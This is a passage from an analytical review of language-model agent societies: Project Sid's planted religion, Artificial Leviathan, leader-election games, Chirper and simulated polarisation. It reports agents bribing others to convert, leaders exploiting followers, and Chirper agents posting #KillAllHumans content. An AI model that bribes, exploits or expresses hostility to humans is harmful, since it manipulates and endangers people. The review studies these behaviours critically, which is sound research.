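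### Memes and a planted religion

The 500-agent world ran once, for two and a half hours. About 200 agents started in six towns and 300 in the countryside. A language model generated random personalities for all of them except 20 priests, whom the designers placed in a town called Meadowbrook. The priests belonged to the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody religion also known as Pastafarianism, and their personas included the goal of converting as many people as possible.

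To study culture, the team had a language model summarise the agents' goals and extract recurring themes, or memes, such as "eco", "dance" and "meditation", then counted how often each appeared. Environmental themes were popular in Woodhaven, while agents in Clearwater preferred pranks. Rural agents produced fewer memes each than townspeople. The team did not assign memes to towns, and their popularity rose and fell at different times.

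With about 33 agents per town, Woodhaven could have started with a few more nature lovers by chance, so the towns' different themes don't necessarily reflect local cultures. Rerunning the simulation with the same personalities assigned to different towns would show whether the themes depend on the agents' personalities or on the town they live in.

The team measured religion by keywords. An agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" counted as a direct convert, and one that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" counted as an indirect convert. Both groups were still growing after two hours, and the religion reached other towns as priests and converts travelled.

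These counts are weak evidence of belief, because an agent that told a priest it had no interest in the Spaghetti Monster would have counted as a direct convert. Agents could also move up from unconverted to indirect to direct convert but never back down, so the total number of converts could not fall. The experiment does show that a phrase can spread through a large population by word of mouth, much as the party invitation did in Smallville.

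To count as a religious faction, converts would also have to trade with, help or defend one another more than they did outsiders they met equally often. The published analysis does not cover whether they did.

### Bribes, gems and torches

In Altera's launch video, as Slashdot recounted, the most active trader was a priest who bribed townspeople to convert. Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* added that agents had formed alliances and adopted gems as a common currency. The report's results include no measurements of bribes, alliances or a currency. Ahn and colleagues also write that their agents cannot invent democratic systems or fiat economies from scratch, because the underlying model has already learned about them from people.

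The bribery may well have happened. Altera ran these worlds every day and found that they always turned out differently, so anyone who watched long enough could have picked out striking scenes. If bribery was common, it would be important, since trading goods for allegiance is one way to build a coalition. Testing for this would mean comparing the priest's gifts to future converts with his gifts to everyone else, then checking whether the converts remained loyal after the gifts stopped.

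The video's narrator also announced that the agents had collected 32 percent of all the items in Minecraft, five times more than anyone had reported for an individual agent. In the report, the matching figure of about 320 of roughly 1,000 items is the combined total of 49 agents whose goal was to explore and gather. The best individual agents collected just over 70 items. The agents played under the same conditions as an earlier test, which had placed agents too far apart to interact, so their combined total is not evidence that they collaborated.

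*MIT Technology Review*, quoted in Robophilosophy's *Human Stuff from AI Characters*, wrote that the agents developed personalities and roles after "just a nudge through text prompting". This is roughly accurate for the identical villagers, but not for the tax experiment or the priests. Yang also told Mitchell that "we essentially prompt them to be pro-social".

According to that interview, Altera's chief technology officer logged into a routine run one day and found torches planted all over the ground. The team traced them to agents that had been unable to find certain villagers and had told the mayor they were lost. The mayor proposed a search party and told his son, a recent convert to Pastafarianism. The son combined the search party with the priest's upcoming religious event and persuaded others to plant torches to guide the lost villagers home.

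Yang calls this completely emergent, apart from telling one agent to run the town and another to spread the religion. Those two roles shaped the story, but nobody scripted how the agents combined them. Several agents also carried out a joint plan in the game world, which is more than the keyword counts show. Still, planting torches takes little effort, and the villagers may not have been lost in any way that mattered to them. A pasta party with a rescue mission is also the sort of plot twist a language model would produce when continuing a story.

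### Later Minecraft societies

Altera soon moved on from this work. In early 2025 Yang was still planning a version for Roblox, another game platform. By August the company had become Fundamental Research Labs and had raised more than $40 million in total, according to its investor Prosus (2025). Its new products were Fairies, an agent that automates tasks on a user's computer, and Shortcut, an agent for Excel.

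No independent rerun of the tax or religion experiment appears to have been published. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing the problem of relying on a single run, in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They cite Project Sid as a simulation that imposes goals or roles. In their own simulation, they gave 50 agents personas and memories but no goals, let them communicate on three simulated social platforms, and ran the same world ten times.

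In every run, broad early contact narrowed to a few lasting pairs. Some pairs formed again in different runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability could explain. These repeats appeared only with the main combination of model and personas, not with the alternatives the team tried. Giving an agent either the persona or the memories of another agent moved its behaviour about 60 percent of the way towards the other agent's. An agent's experiences during a run can therefore matter as much as the persona its designers wrote.

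Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (October 2026) used Minecraft again, with much stronger models. The start-up investor and a company called Olam Labs put 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents into a survival world for three hours with the goal "Build a thriving civilization". They supplied a directory of agents, private messaging and a shared computer, but no leader, laws or occupations.

The agents harvested almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds. Ada, the first name in the directory, became the de facto leader, and others messaged her for approval. Monsters killed many of the agents after nightfall, and 22 of the run's 34 deaths came before minute 20. Surviving and respawned agents retreated into crowded shelters, where they set up a ration ledger, written rules and permits, and appointed operators. An agent called Ines approved food withdrawals, at one point authorising a hungry colleague to take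 a single cooked cod from a named chest. Four agents spent 11 minutes deciding who alone should apply bone meal, a fertiliser, to one wheat field, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026).

The headline of *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* (Tyson, 2026) blames the failure on bureaucracy. Y Combinator's own account gives at least as much weight to the deaths and the lack of food, and rationing is a sensible response to both. The rationing is also closer to a coalition than anything Project Sid measured, because hungry agents asked permission before eating from a common stock. A better test of a coalition would be whether the agents obeyed when Ines refused permission.

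Two features of the run are reasons not to read too much strategy into the agents' behavior. Ada's authority apparently came from her place in a list, which the researchers could check by shuffling the directory. Also, an agent that died lost only the gear it was carrying, yet the colony responded as people in a survival story would, by hiding indoors and abandoning its ambitious projects. Some caution was reasonable, since lost tools matter when supplies are short, but Ada eventually told agents to sit idle in closed shelters until someone assigned them a task.

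A smaller team with a much more specific goal did far better that month. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four agents to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, and assigned no roles. The agents divided the work, shared what they learned and recovered items for one another. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 605 deaths. Each sent about 57 chat messages in that time, while the agents in Y Combinator's colony averaged about 118 each in three hours. This contrast fits Altera's earlier finding that agents made the fastest technical progress when they communicated little, but it doesn't prove that talking less helps, because the Gemini agents also had a shared memory and a goal that the game could confirm.

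## Artificial Leviathan: nine agents and the emergence of a sovereign

Project Sid's citizens voted on a tax that the designers had written. Artificial Leviathan, a smaller experiment from the same year, gave its nine agents no laws, officials or votes, yet every baseline run ended with all of them under one ruler.

The experiment is based on *Leviathan* (1651), in which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government live in a state of nature, a "war of all against all". Goods are scarce, nobody can trust anyone else's promises, and even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with help from others. Reason and the fear of death therefore lead people to make a social contract, in which they hand the right to govern themselves to a sovereign with enough power to keep the peace. Hobbes thought promises alone were not enough. *AgentCity* (2026),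 a design for economies of AI agents, quotes his line "Covenants, without the sword, are but words" to justify automatic penalties.

### The rules of the game

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a survival world with nine agents running on GPT-3.5. Each agent starts with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and eats 1 unit of food a day. Once a day, it can farm, trade, rob or donate. Farming yields the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. Trading requires the other agent's consent. No agent donated in any run.

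When one agent tries to rob another of food or land, the target can resist or concede. If it resists, the two fight, and the outcome depends on their fixed strengths:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

Two equally strong agents each win half their fights. An agent with a one-point advantage wins 73 percent of fights, and one with a two-point advantage wins 88 percent. The winner gains food or land, as well as social position, which is a ranking based on wealth and victories.

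An agent that concedes to a robber becomes its subordinate permanently. The superior may take any amount of the subordinate's land or food, and in return should protect it from others. If the superior later concedes to a third agent, all its subordinates come under that agent too. Dai and colleagues call each of these relationships a social contract. A commonwealth has formed once all the other agents are subordinate to one sovereign, directly or through a chain of superiors. Hobbes would have called this a commonwealth by acquisition, in which the defeated submit to a conqueror, as opposed to one that people establish by agreement among themselves.

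The world is less harsh than it sounds, and much of the war of all against all comes from the agents' instructions. Ten units of land yield 5 units of food on average, enough for five days, and an agent with that much land harvests less than its daily ration only one time in ten. But the prompt requires any agent with less than 1 unit of food to rob, even though farming would usually feed it. It also describes the agents as self-centred, frees them from "any ethical considerations" and suggests robbery as a way to get food early on.

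### What changed under a sovereign

In the run that Dai and colleagues plot day by day, more than 60 percent of actions were robberies at first. By day 21, all the other agents had submitted to a single sovereign. The table gives averages from before and after a sovereign emerged, taken over 85 runs, some of which had altered settings.

| Share of all actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 0.391 | 0.037 |
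| Robbery that the target resisted | 0.312 | 0.010 |
| Farming | 0.477 | 0.737 |
| Trade offers | 0.132 | 0.228 |
| Accepted trades | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Trade rose because agents had more days for farming and trading once robbery stopped. They divided those days between the two much as they had before. If robbery is left out, trade offers made up 22 percent of actions before the commonwealth and 24 percent after it. Agents accepted about a third of trade offers before and 30 percent after, so the rise in trade is not evidence of growing trust.

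The rules explain much of the decline in robbery. A subordinate may not initiate any action against its superior and may target only members of its own group. According to the description of the world, agents can rob "those who are not subordinates in commonwealth", which seems to exclude fellow subordinates as well. A subordinate that follows all of these rules has nobody left to rob. The sovereign can still rob its subordinates, but according to its prompt, doing so brings no extra fame. The agents did not follow the rules perfectly. About a quarter of the remaining robberies met resistance, and subordinates may not resist a superior, so some subordinates were probably still robbing one another.

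### Eight concessions

The rules also guarantee a single sovereign, as long as heads (agents with no superior) keep conceding to one another. The game starts with nine heads, and each time one concedes to another, the number falls by one because the conceding agent brings all its followers with it. The number never rises again because a subordinate cannot leave or choose a different superior, so one head remains after eight concessions.

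This argument holds for any number of agents, whatever their reasons for conceding. If a coin toss, rather than the language model, decided each time whether an agent resisted or conceded, the society would still end up under one sovereign. Running this version would provide a useful null model, because any difference between it and the GPT-3.5 society, for example in who submits to whom, would have to come from the model's choices.

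Subordinates cannot revolt under these rules. They cannot refuse their superior individually, and they cannot fight as a group because the win formula compares only two agents' strengths. This removes one of Hobbes's premises, that the weak can band together against the strong. Hobbes also held that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them, but here the contract continues whether or not the superior protects anyone, and the four actions do not include protecting or punishing.

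*Same Method, Different Task* (2026), a critique of social simulation with language models, offers a stricter standard for results like this one. It argues that emergence is easy to produce, since even very simple programs generate patterns that nobody designed, but that cooperation and norms exist only where an agent could do better for itself by acting against the group. By that standard, the finished commonwealth is neither cooperation nor a tested coalition, because nobody in it can act against the group. Subordinates who give up land and food have no option of keeping them.

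The rival groups that exist before the final concession look more like factions, since members deal only with their own side. But the prompt requires this too. A network built from subordinates' trades would show neat communities around each superior, which would be traceable to one sentence of the subordinates' instructions.

### Memory, sampling and personality

The settings affect how long the eight concessions take. If the chance that one head concedes to another on a given day is a constant *p*, a single sovereign emerges after 8/*p* days on average, which is about 21 days when *p* is 0.38 and about 90 days when it is 0.09. Making agents more stubborn therefore delays the sovereign, and prevents one only if concessions practically stop.

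Agents normally remembered their last 30 events. When they could remember only one day, a commonwealth took more than 90 days to form on average, and in some runs none formed. Across 83 runs, commonwealths tended to form sooner when agents had longer memories (a correlation of −0.38, so memory accounts for about 15 percent of the variation). Erasing an agent's memory whenever it became a superior or a subordinate raised the average time to form a commonwealth from 21 days to 36.

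Dai and colleagues conclude that agents with longer memories recognise sooner that conceding is the better choice, because they recall their defeats. But an agent facing a robber already reads in its prompt that it "wouldn't want to concede" if it has never lost to this robber, and that resistance stops being the best choice only after many losses to the same one. Each agent acts once a day, so an agent with a one-day memory can remember at most one robbery by any given robber and never meets the condition for conceding. The finding is therefore not clear evidence of strategy, since the agents may have weighed their chances or just followed the prompt.

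The team also varied top-p, a setting that limits the model to its more probable words. Low values made agents more predictable and delayed or prevented a commonwealth. At 0.5, the agents did nothing except rob and resist. Close to 1, they began choosing actions that did not exist in the simulation, such as "party" and "inherit".

Dai and colleagues wrote the prompts so that the most probable answer would also be the most rational one. If this worked, the most rational agents in the top-p runs were the worst at leaving the state of nature. That would count against the view in *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a review of agent simulations, that the experiment is close to Hobbes's original vision, in which rational self-interest produces collective order. Dai and colleagues suggest that predictable agents were unwilling to accept a lifetime of subordination, or that the runs were too short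 for them to give in.

Personality and population size mattered little. Changing the aggressiveness or covetousness in the prompts produced no clear pattern, and societies of 5 or 15 agents robbed, farmed and traded about as much as societies of nine. Most of the correlations between the adjusted parameters and behaviour were below 0.1, both before and after the commonwealth formed. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that their result doesn't depend on particular settings. That is fair for the settings they varied, but they did not vary whether concessions were permanent. If the simulation's rules guarantee the result, it would appear whatever the agents' personalities.

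### What the agents decided

The agents still chose whom to rob and when to give in, and these choices helped determine which of them became sovereign and how long the fighting lasted. Robbers also waited longer before robbing again if their last target had resisted than if it had conceded. This is modest evidence that the agents learned from consequences, though their prompt included an instruction to rob more if robbing had worked.

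In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Dai and colleagues call the result "structurally Hobbesian", meaning that competition over scarce goods leads to violence, and many self-interested decisions then produce a central authority that no agent planned. They do not claim that GPT-3.5 fears death or reasons about justice as Hobbes's people do. This limited claim is a good answer to critics who find the agents' psychology too thin, but it doesn't answer the counting argument, because the structure that produces the sovereign is the concession rule, which the designers wrote.

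The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* claims more, citing the experiment as showing that agents can "spontaneously establish institutions through dialogue and experience". The agents had experience, but they could not converse. They could only make and respond to trade offers and robbery attempts, and the institution consisted of choosing CONCEDE over RESIST, the two permitted responses to a robbery.

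### Rulers that agents can leave

A fairer test would let the number of leaders rise as well as fall. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) comes closest so far. Its 30 agents, running on GPT-6 Luna, can stay independent, join a group under a leader (a "centre"), or volunteer to lead one. Each group bears a fixed cost of 1 per round, which its *m* members share equally, and followers lose a further 0.6 by giving up control. Joining an honest leader is therefore worthwhile only if 1 − 1/*m* is at least 0.6, which requires at least three members.

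A leader can also exploit a follower, taking 0.4 from it in each of the five rounds before members can next leave. The follower then leaves, which raises the leader's own share of the cost by 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) in a group of *m*. This increase is 0.17 per round in a group of three but less than 0.006 in a group of 14, so the leader of a large group loses little. With a 99 percent chance that the game continues after each round, the threat of departure deters exploitation only in groups of up to seven.

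No lasting sovereign appeared. All ten runs, including the five that began with all 30 agents under one leader, had periods with at least two groups of three to seven members. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues recorded 200 periods in total, 117 of which had such groups. Groups grew to as many as 14 agents, lost exploited members and re-formed.

The setup also builds in some of this, but in the opposite direction. Exploited followers had to leave, and the system appointed a new leader at random whenever independent agents volunteered. Luna agents volunteered in 97 percent of cases, so rivals were almost certain to appear once leaders began exploiting people. But the agents themselves chose whether to exploit, and their choices varied with the incentives. Luna began exploiting someone new in 21 percent of decisions in groups of three to seven and in 28 percent in larger groups. The larger GPT-6 Sol,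 facing the same decisions, did so in 31 and 44 percent. This fits the strategic reading better than anything in *Artificial Leviathan*. In the runs that started under one leader, however, followers ended up slightly worse off overall than if they had stayed independent.

Liu and Xiong (2026), in *MASS*, also found that a ruler is not inevitable. In their stateless society, leaders emerged only when a parameter for the effectiveness of fighting reached 0.86. However, the close match with theory is less impressive because their system plans a path for the agents that keeps them on the research question, in this case whether states need conflict to form.

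### Rulers that agents can vote out

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, let groups of five agents elect a manager who could fine or reward them. The agents played a public goods game and voted again every five rounds. Groups running on a single model never replaced their first manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. If agents had voted at random, the incumbent would have won roughly one election in five. The designers created the office, but no rule kept the same agent in it. Many agents voted for challengers, but they split their votes among several, and the incumbent won with the largest share.

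The same experiments cast some doubt on Hobbes's remark about the sword. Without a manager or any communication, Grok 3 agents contributed to the common pool in 4.5 percent of cases. When they could talk, the figure rose to 95 percent, even though no one could punish them. Qwen Plus agents that could talk reached only 62 percent and often broke their promises. Groups that contained both models drifted back towards free-riding unless they had a manager, so enforcement did help when there was more than one persistent free-rider. Private bargains were also a poor basis for a coalition, since the agents kept only 18 percent of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from vote to reward.

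Whether a ruler benefits the group seems to depend on what the ruler can take. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents harvested a shared resource that would run out if they took too much. Elected leaders proposed a policy each cycle but had no special right to the harvest. Groups with these leaders earned 55 percent more than groups without them and survived more than twice as long.

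Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, made one of four agents a "king" that moved last and could take everything the others had left. Four equal GPT-5 agents kept their resource going for all 12 rounds in every run, but with a king they never did, and lasted 3.8 rounds on average. A greedy sovereign in *Artificial Leviathan* could not do this kind of damage, because land there keeps producing food no matter who owns it. GPT-4o's kings took less than a third of what remained, on average, and their societies survived. In the surviving run that Borah plots, the GPT-4o king took little until the last round, then took a large share when there was no future harvest to protect.

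## Chirper and simulated social media: groups among agents with written personas

Agents on a social network have much less at stake in their groups than the agents that fought over food in *Artificial Leviathan*. They cannot starve or have their land taken, and they lose nothing by following another agent. Their networks still split into clusters of similar agents, often along lines already written into their personas.

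### How Chirper works

Chirper.ai, which opened in April 2023, resembles X (formerly Twitter), but only AI agents post there. A person creates an agent by writing a short description of its identity, interests and personality, and can then only watch. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, explain that the platform wraps this description in a longer prompt that tells the agent to pursue its own goals and build relationships. At each turn the agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as following a suggested account, liking a recent post, writing a post, replying, searching for a word or browsing trending topics. Its memory is a brief summary of past encounters that records details such as whether dealings with another agent went well or badly.

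It is less clear which models ran the agents. Fadaei and colleagues describe a pool of models and a move from OpenAI models to open-source ones around July 2023. They also name Claude 3.7 as the main model of the period, which must be a mistake, because Anthropic did not release it until 2025.

Two teams have analysed roughly the first year of Chirper. Fadaei and colleagues collected records from 1 May 2023 to 28 April 2024, covering 74,889 agents, more than 140 million posts and about 1.6 million follows. They kept the 20,080 agents that wrote mainly in English and had posted at least 100 times. Dropping replies and reposts left 1.56 million posts, about 1 percent of the original number. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analyses 7 million English posts by 32,000 active agents. Both studies therefore describe busy English-speaking agents.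 Fadaei and colleagues' analysis also leaves out replies, where quarrels and mutual support would be easiest to see.

### Communities of similar agents

Hashemi and Macy ran a community-detection algorithm on the follow network and ignored communities with less than 1 percent of the population. To compare what agents wrote about, they converted each post into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and averaged the lists for each agent. They measured how similar these averages were using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. For each agent, they then divided its average similarity to its own community by its average similarity to 100 random agents outside it. The ratio averaged 1.22.

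Members of a community therefore wrote about somewhat more similar things than strangers did. The size of the difference is hard to judge from a ratio, since 1.22 could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.61 or from 0.10 to 0.12. Hashemi and Macy also don't report the number of communities or a modularity score, so it is unclear how sharply the network divided.

To test whether agents were already alike when they connected, Hashemi and Macy compared the accounts an agent followed in a given month with accounts it did not follow. The followed accounts were 1.91 times as similar to the agent. They interpret this as agents being 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents, but the ratio compares similarities, not probabilities. Their formula also averages an agent's posts without excluding those written after the follow, so later convergence may have raised the figure.

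Another problem is that both ratios compare an agent's contacts with agents it may never have come across. An agent with a persona about cats will probably search for cats, find other cat agents and follow some of them, even if it has no preference for cat lovers among the accounts it sees. A better comparison would use accounts that the platform suggested and the agent declined. Separating agents by creator would also help, because one person can write many similar personas. Fadaei and colleagues had the creators' usernames, but neither team reports such a check.

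Hashemi and Macy also found that connected agents became more alike. Their similarity rose about sixfold over a year, while agents' posts moved away from their original personas. The rise also appeared among 4,805 agents that had no persona, so shared persona text can't explain it in their case. It could still reflect a drift across the whole platform. The underlying models changed during the year, and posts also became easier for a detector to recognise as AI-written, which suggests that agents in general were settling into a common style. Tracking unconnected pairs over the same months would show whether connected agents converged more than unconnected ones.

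### Separating selection from influence

Fadaei and colleagues addressed this problem more directly, for a single trait. Each week, GPT-4o-mini read everything an agent had posted and scored the language from 0 (masculine) to 100 (feminine). The same prompt, tested on 1,000 human Twitter users, identified their gender correctly 84 percent of the time.

Individual agents' scores fluctuated a good deal, but every week agents tended to follow others with similar scores. The team compared each weekly network with 200 randomised versions. Half kept each agent's number of followers and follows, and the other half also kept the pattern of follows within and between busy and quiet agents. The similarity between agents and those they followed almost disappeared in both sets.

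To measure selection, the researchers took pairs of unlinked agents and estimated the odds that one would follow the other in the next week. They controlled for the overall rate of following and the tendency to follow back. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation in gender score lowered the odds by 17.5 percent. The effect was unclear in weeks 9 to 16 and reversed slightly between weeks 17 and 32, when agents favoured accounts with gender scores unlike their own. The original effect returned towards the end of the year.

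To measure influence, they modelled how an agent's score changed from one week to the next:

change in score = *φ* × own score last week + *γ* × average score of followed agents last week + agent effect + week effect

The agent effect absorbs anything constant about an agent, including its persona, and the week effect absorbs events that affect all agents equally. *γ* then measures the influence of the accounts the agent follows. Those accounts may also be reacting to the agent, so the team estimated their average from accounts that the agent's contacts followed but the agent did not.

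With this correction, *γ* was indistinguishable from zero until week 32. It then rose to 0.07 standard deviations in weeks 33 to 40 and 0.25 in weeks 41 to 48, before becoming uncertain again. Agents seem to have chosen similar contacts first and adapted to them later. Fadaei and colleagues note the same order in studies of human friendships.

This is the best evidence from Chirper that agents changed one another, though the trait being measured may not be gender. One agent scored 20 for a week of posts about extreme sports and a technology company, and the scoring model's explanations for other low scores mention adventure, archaeology and competition. If two extreme-sports fans follow each other because they share that hobby, the analysis counts this as gender homophily. The randomised networks can't correct for this because they shuffle the links but keep the same scores. The two-step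 method has a similar weakness, since a topic that spreads through a whole neighbourhood reaches both the agent and the accounts two steps away.

Some of the similarity also came from the personas. Creators could state an agent's gender in its profile, and their descriptions set its hobbies. Personas do not as easily explain the weekly changes in the scores, because they stayed the same from week to week.

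### Toxicity and ideology

About 31 percent of the agents in Hashemi and Macy's data wrote at least one post that a standard tool rated as toxic. To see whether toxic agents tended to link to each other, the team measured assortativity, a score that adjusts for how many links each group has. It is 0 when links are unrelated to a trait and 1 when every link joins two agents that share it. The agents' score was 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two networks of human users. When the team counted only agents with at least four toxic posts as toxic, the score rose to 0.10, still about half the human level.

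Under that stricter definition, links between toxic and non-toxic agents were also 1.66 times as common as the sizes of the two groups would predict. This is compatible with positive assortativity if the toxic agents had many links to both groups. They appear to have been well connected rather than isolated from the other agents.

The political results need similar caution. Hashemi and Macy selected 168,591 posts that contained political keywords and had GPT-4o-mini label each one three times, once each as a liberal, a conservative and a moderate. They used the majority label, and people decided the cases without a majority. The network analysis included only agents with at least five political posts and a clear leaning, which left 1,678 liberals and 310 conservatives.

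| Measure | Chirper agents | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-party links, relative to chance | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Same-party links, relative to chance | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Polarisation score | 0.78 | 0.33–0.42 |
| Assortativity | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Hashemi and Macy conclude that the agents clustered less by group than people do but were more polarised. The polarisation score measures how far an agent's connections lean to one side, from 0 (an even mix) to 1 (all on one side). Since 84 percent of these agents were liberal, an agent with randomly chosen connections would score about 0.69. Most of the agents' score of 0.78 therefore comes from the small number of conservatives.

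An assortativity of 0.13 means that cross-party links were only 13 percent rarer than expected given the number of links on each side. The figure of 0.34 for cross-party links suggests stronger avoidance, but it is relative to the number of agents on each side, not the number of links. Both figures can be true if conservative agents had few links of any kind. On this reading, they were a small and poorly connected minority, and there is little sign of two rival blocs.

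Hashemi and Macy also tested how well an agent's persona predicts its later opinions. They trained a classifier on samples split evenly between two sides, so guessing would be right half the time. From the persona alone, the classifier predicted whether an agent was positive or negative about humans with 83 percent accuracy, and whether it was liberal or conservative with 63 percent accuracy. Adding the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours raised these figures to 85 and 68 percent. The agents' views of humans, but much less their politics, were therefore largely predictable from text that a person wrote before the agents interacted. The gain from adding neighbours' data could reflect their influence on the agent or the agent's choice of whom to follow.

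### Hashtags that resemble movements

The nearest thing to a political movement on Chirper was #AIRights, a hashtag that 1,833 agents used to argue for equality between AI and humans. It appeared in April 2023 and peaked in July 2023 and March 2024. Another hashtag, #KillAllHumans, involved 91 agents and accompanied posts about a fictional "Human Extinction Celebration". The first agent to use #AIRights had 71 followers, about twice the average, while the first to use #KillAllHumans had nine. Hashemi and Macy suggest that this difference helped #AIRights spread and kept #KillAllHumans local. With only one case of each, the content of the messages could explain the difference in spread just as well.

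The researchers also found two poles of opinion about humans, one very positive and one very negative. They scored each post about humans as +1, 0 or −1, then averaged the scores for each agent. An agent with only one such post can only average +1, 0 or −1, and the researchers state no minimum number of posts. Some of the apparent polarisation may therefore come from agents that posted about humans only once.

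Using a hashtag shows at most that an agent holds an opinion. Supporters of #AIRights would have been acting together if, for example, they had organised likes for each other's posts or dislikes for their opponents' posts. Chirper's agents could like, dislike and reply, so researchers could look for such campaigns, but neither study reports doing so. Fadaei and colleagues also could not see whether agents left a group after a disagreement, because their data contain no unfollows. The two studies establish that Chirper had communities whose members resembled one another, but they provide only weak evidence of political factions and none of coalitions.

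### A simulated platform that divides by party

Researchers who build their own platform know what each persona contains. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023), an early study of this kind, compared three news feeds and found that agents talked more constructively across party lines when the feed highlighted posts that both sides had liked. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), groups of ChatGPT-based agents discussed set topics and moved towards extreme positions, partly by adopting the opinions of the agents they talked to.

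In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) studied how such echo chambers form in a network that agents build themselves. They gave 500 agents personas based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. At each of 10,000 steps, one agent saw ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five popular ones from elsewhere. It could repost one of them or comment on a news headline, and could follow accounts whose posts it shared. They ran the simulation five times with GPT-4o-mini.

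They measured the resulting division with the E–I index:

E–I = (external links − internal links) / (external links + internal links)

External links join agents of different parties, and internal links join agents of the same party. The index is −1 if all links are internal and 0 if half are. It averaged −0.84, so about 92 percent of follow links were internal. On a map of the network, the communities that an algorithm found from the links alone also closely matched the parties. The most-followed tenth of agents had 75 to 80 percent of all followers.

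Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, in deliberately extreme forms:

- **Chronological feed.** The most popular agent's following fell from about 203 to 56, but agents still followed their own party, and extreme partisans gained a larger advantage in attention.
- **Less weight for popular posts.** Attention became somewhat more equal, with no effect on the party divide.
- **More posts from the other party.** Agents saw more of their opponents' posts but went on engaging mainly with their own side.
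- **More posts that show empathy and reasoning.** This had the largest effect on the divide, moving the index to −0.74, or about 13 cross-party follows in 100. It also concentrated attention on fewer posts.
- **Hidden follower and repost counts.** Agents followed and reposted more, and the divide hardly changed.
- **Hidden biographies.** This made almost no difference either, so agents did not need a profile that stated an author's party in order to sort themselves.

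The researchers suggest that the cause lies in the basic design of such platforms. Agents repost what provokes them, reposts determine which accounts others discover and follow, and those follows determine what everyone sees next. The researchers describe this as happening without recommendation algorithms. That description doesn't quite fit their main simulation, which promoted popular posts, but the divide persisted in the chronological version, which supports their point.

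### Removing a few sentences from the personas

*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) left the platform alone and changed the personas, which the remedies had not touched. A typical persona on this platform included the statement "You are a strong Democrat", a list of people and groups the agent loved or hated, and the candidate it had voted for in 2020. The team removed these three elements one after another. Agents kept their demographics, interests, the problems they considered most important and their general ideology, such as "slightly liberal". Each setting had ten runs, usually with 500 agents and 5,000 steps.

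Almost no agent with a full persona followed anyone from the other party. Removing the lists of loves and hates had little effect. Also removing the statement of party identity moved the network most of the way from complete segregation to integration. With all three elements removed, the share of cross-party links came close to the 21.5 percent that an earlier study had found among US legislators on Twitter. The pattern held across four language models.

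The camps existed before the agents had read any posts. In an initial questionnaire, every Democratic agent with a full persona described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent with a full persona said the same about Democrats. Their ratings of the two parties on a scale from 0 to 100 were also about 15 points further apart than those of the survey respondents the researchers had based the agents on. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a survey forces people to take positions on subjects they may rarely think about, and that a persona turns each answer into a constant instruction.

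Removing the same statements only from the public biographies made little difference, which fits the earlier result with hidden biographies. The sorting depended much more on the description in each agent's own prompt than on the labels it could see on other agents.

In another test, the team told half the agents "You love soccer" and the other half "You hate soccer". The political divide stayed the same. But as the team removed political statements from the personas, agents increasingly sorted themselves by their feelings about soccer, though never as strongly as they had by party.

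This means the party split was nearly built in. Without the sentences, the segregation largely disappeared even though the cycle of reposting and following continued, so the platform's design cannot have been enough to cause it. The cycle may better explain the inequality in attention, which fell sharply under a chronological feed. The shorter personas are not necessarily more accurate, because many Americans are strong Democrats or Republicans. Michailidis and colleagues found no version that matched all their data on real people.

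The camps on this platform count as factions because members favoured their own side and described the other with contempt. They could not become coalitions because agents could only post, repost and follow, and no group had anything to gain by coordinating these actions.

### Larger simulators: AgentSociety and OASIS

Similar effects have appeared in simulations with many more agents, though size adds less than one might expect. Van Duijn and colleagues describe AgentSociety as a city of more than 10,000 agents that travel, work and shop, with behaviour controlled more strictly than in Smallville so that the simulation can run at that scale. Jinghua Piao, its lead author, also led a 2025 study of polarisation. As Fadaei and colleagues summarise it, agents formed groups with others who held similar opinions, and discussion then drove polarisation. This is an echo chamber, which involves no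 joint action.

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a simulator of X and Reddit that can hold a million agents. Its polarisation test used 196 agents, with profiles taken from real X users. The agents, prompted to start with cautious views, discussed whether a writer should risk everything on a great novel or keep writing ordinary ones. Every ten steps, the researchers asked each agent for its advice, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether it was more cautious than the agent's original answer. Over 80 steps it usually was, especially when the agents ran on a version of their model that lacked safety training.

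Psychologists call this group polarisation, meaning that people who already agree become more extreme after talking. It does not require two sides, and here the prompt had placed all the agents on the same one. Running the test with agents that answered the same question repeatedly but never read each other's posts would show how much the discussion contributed.

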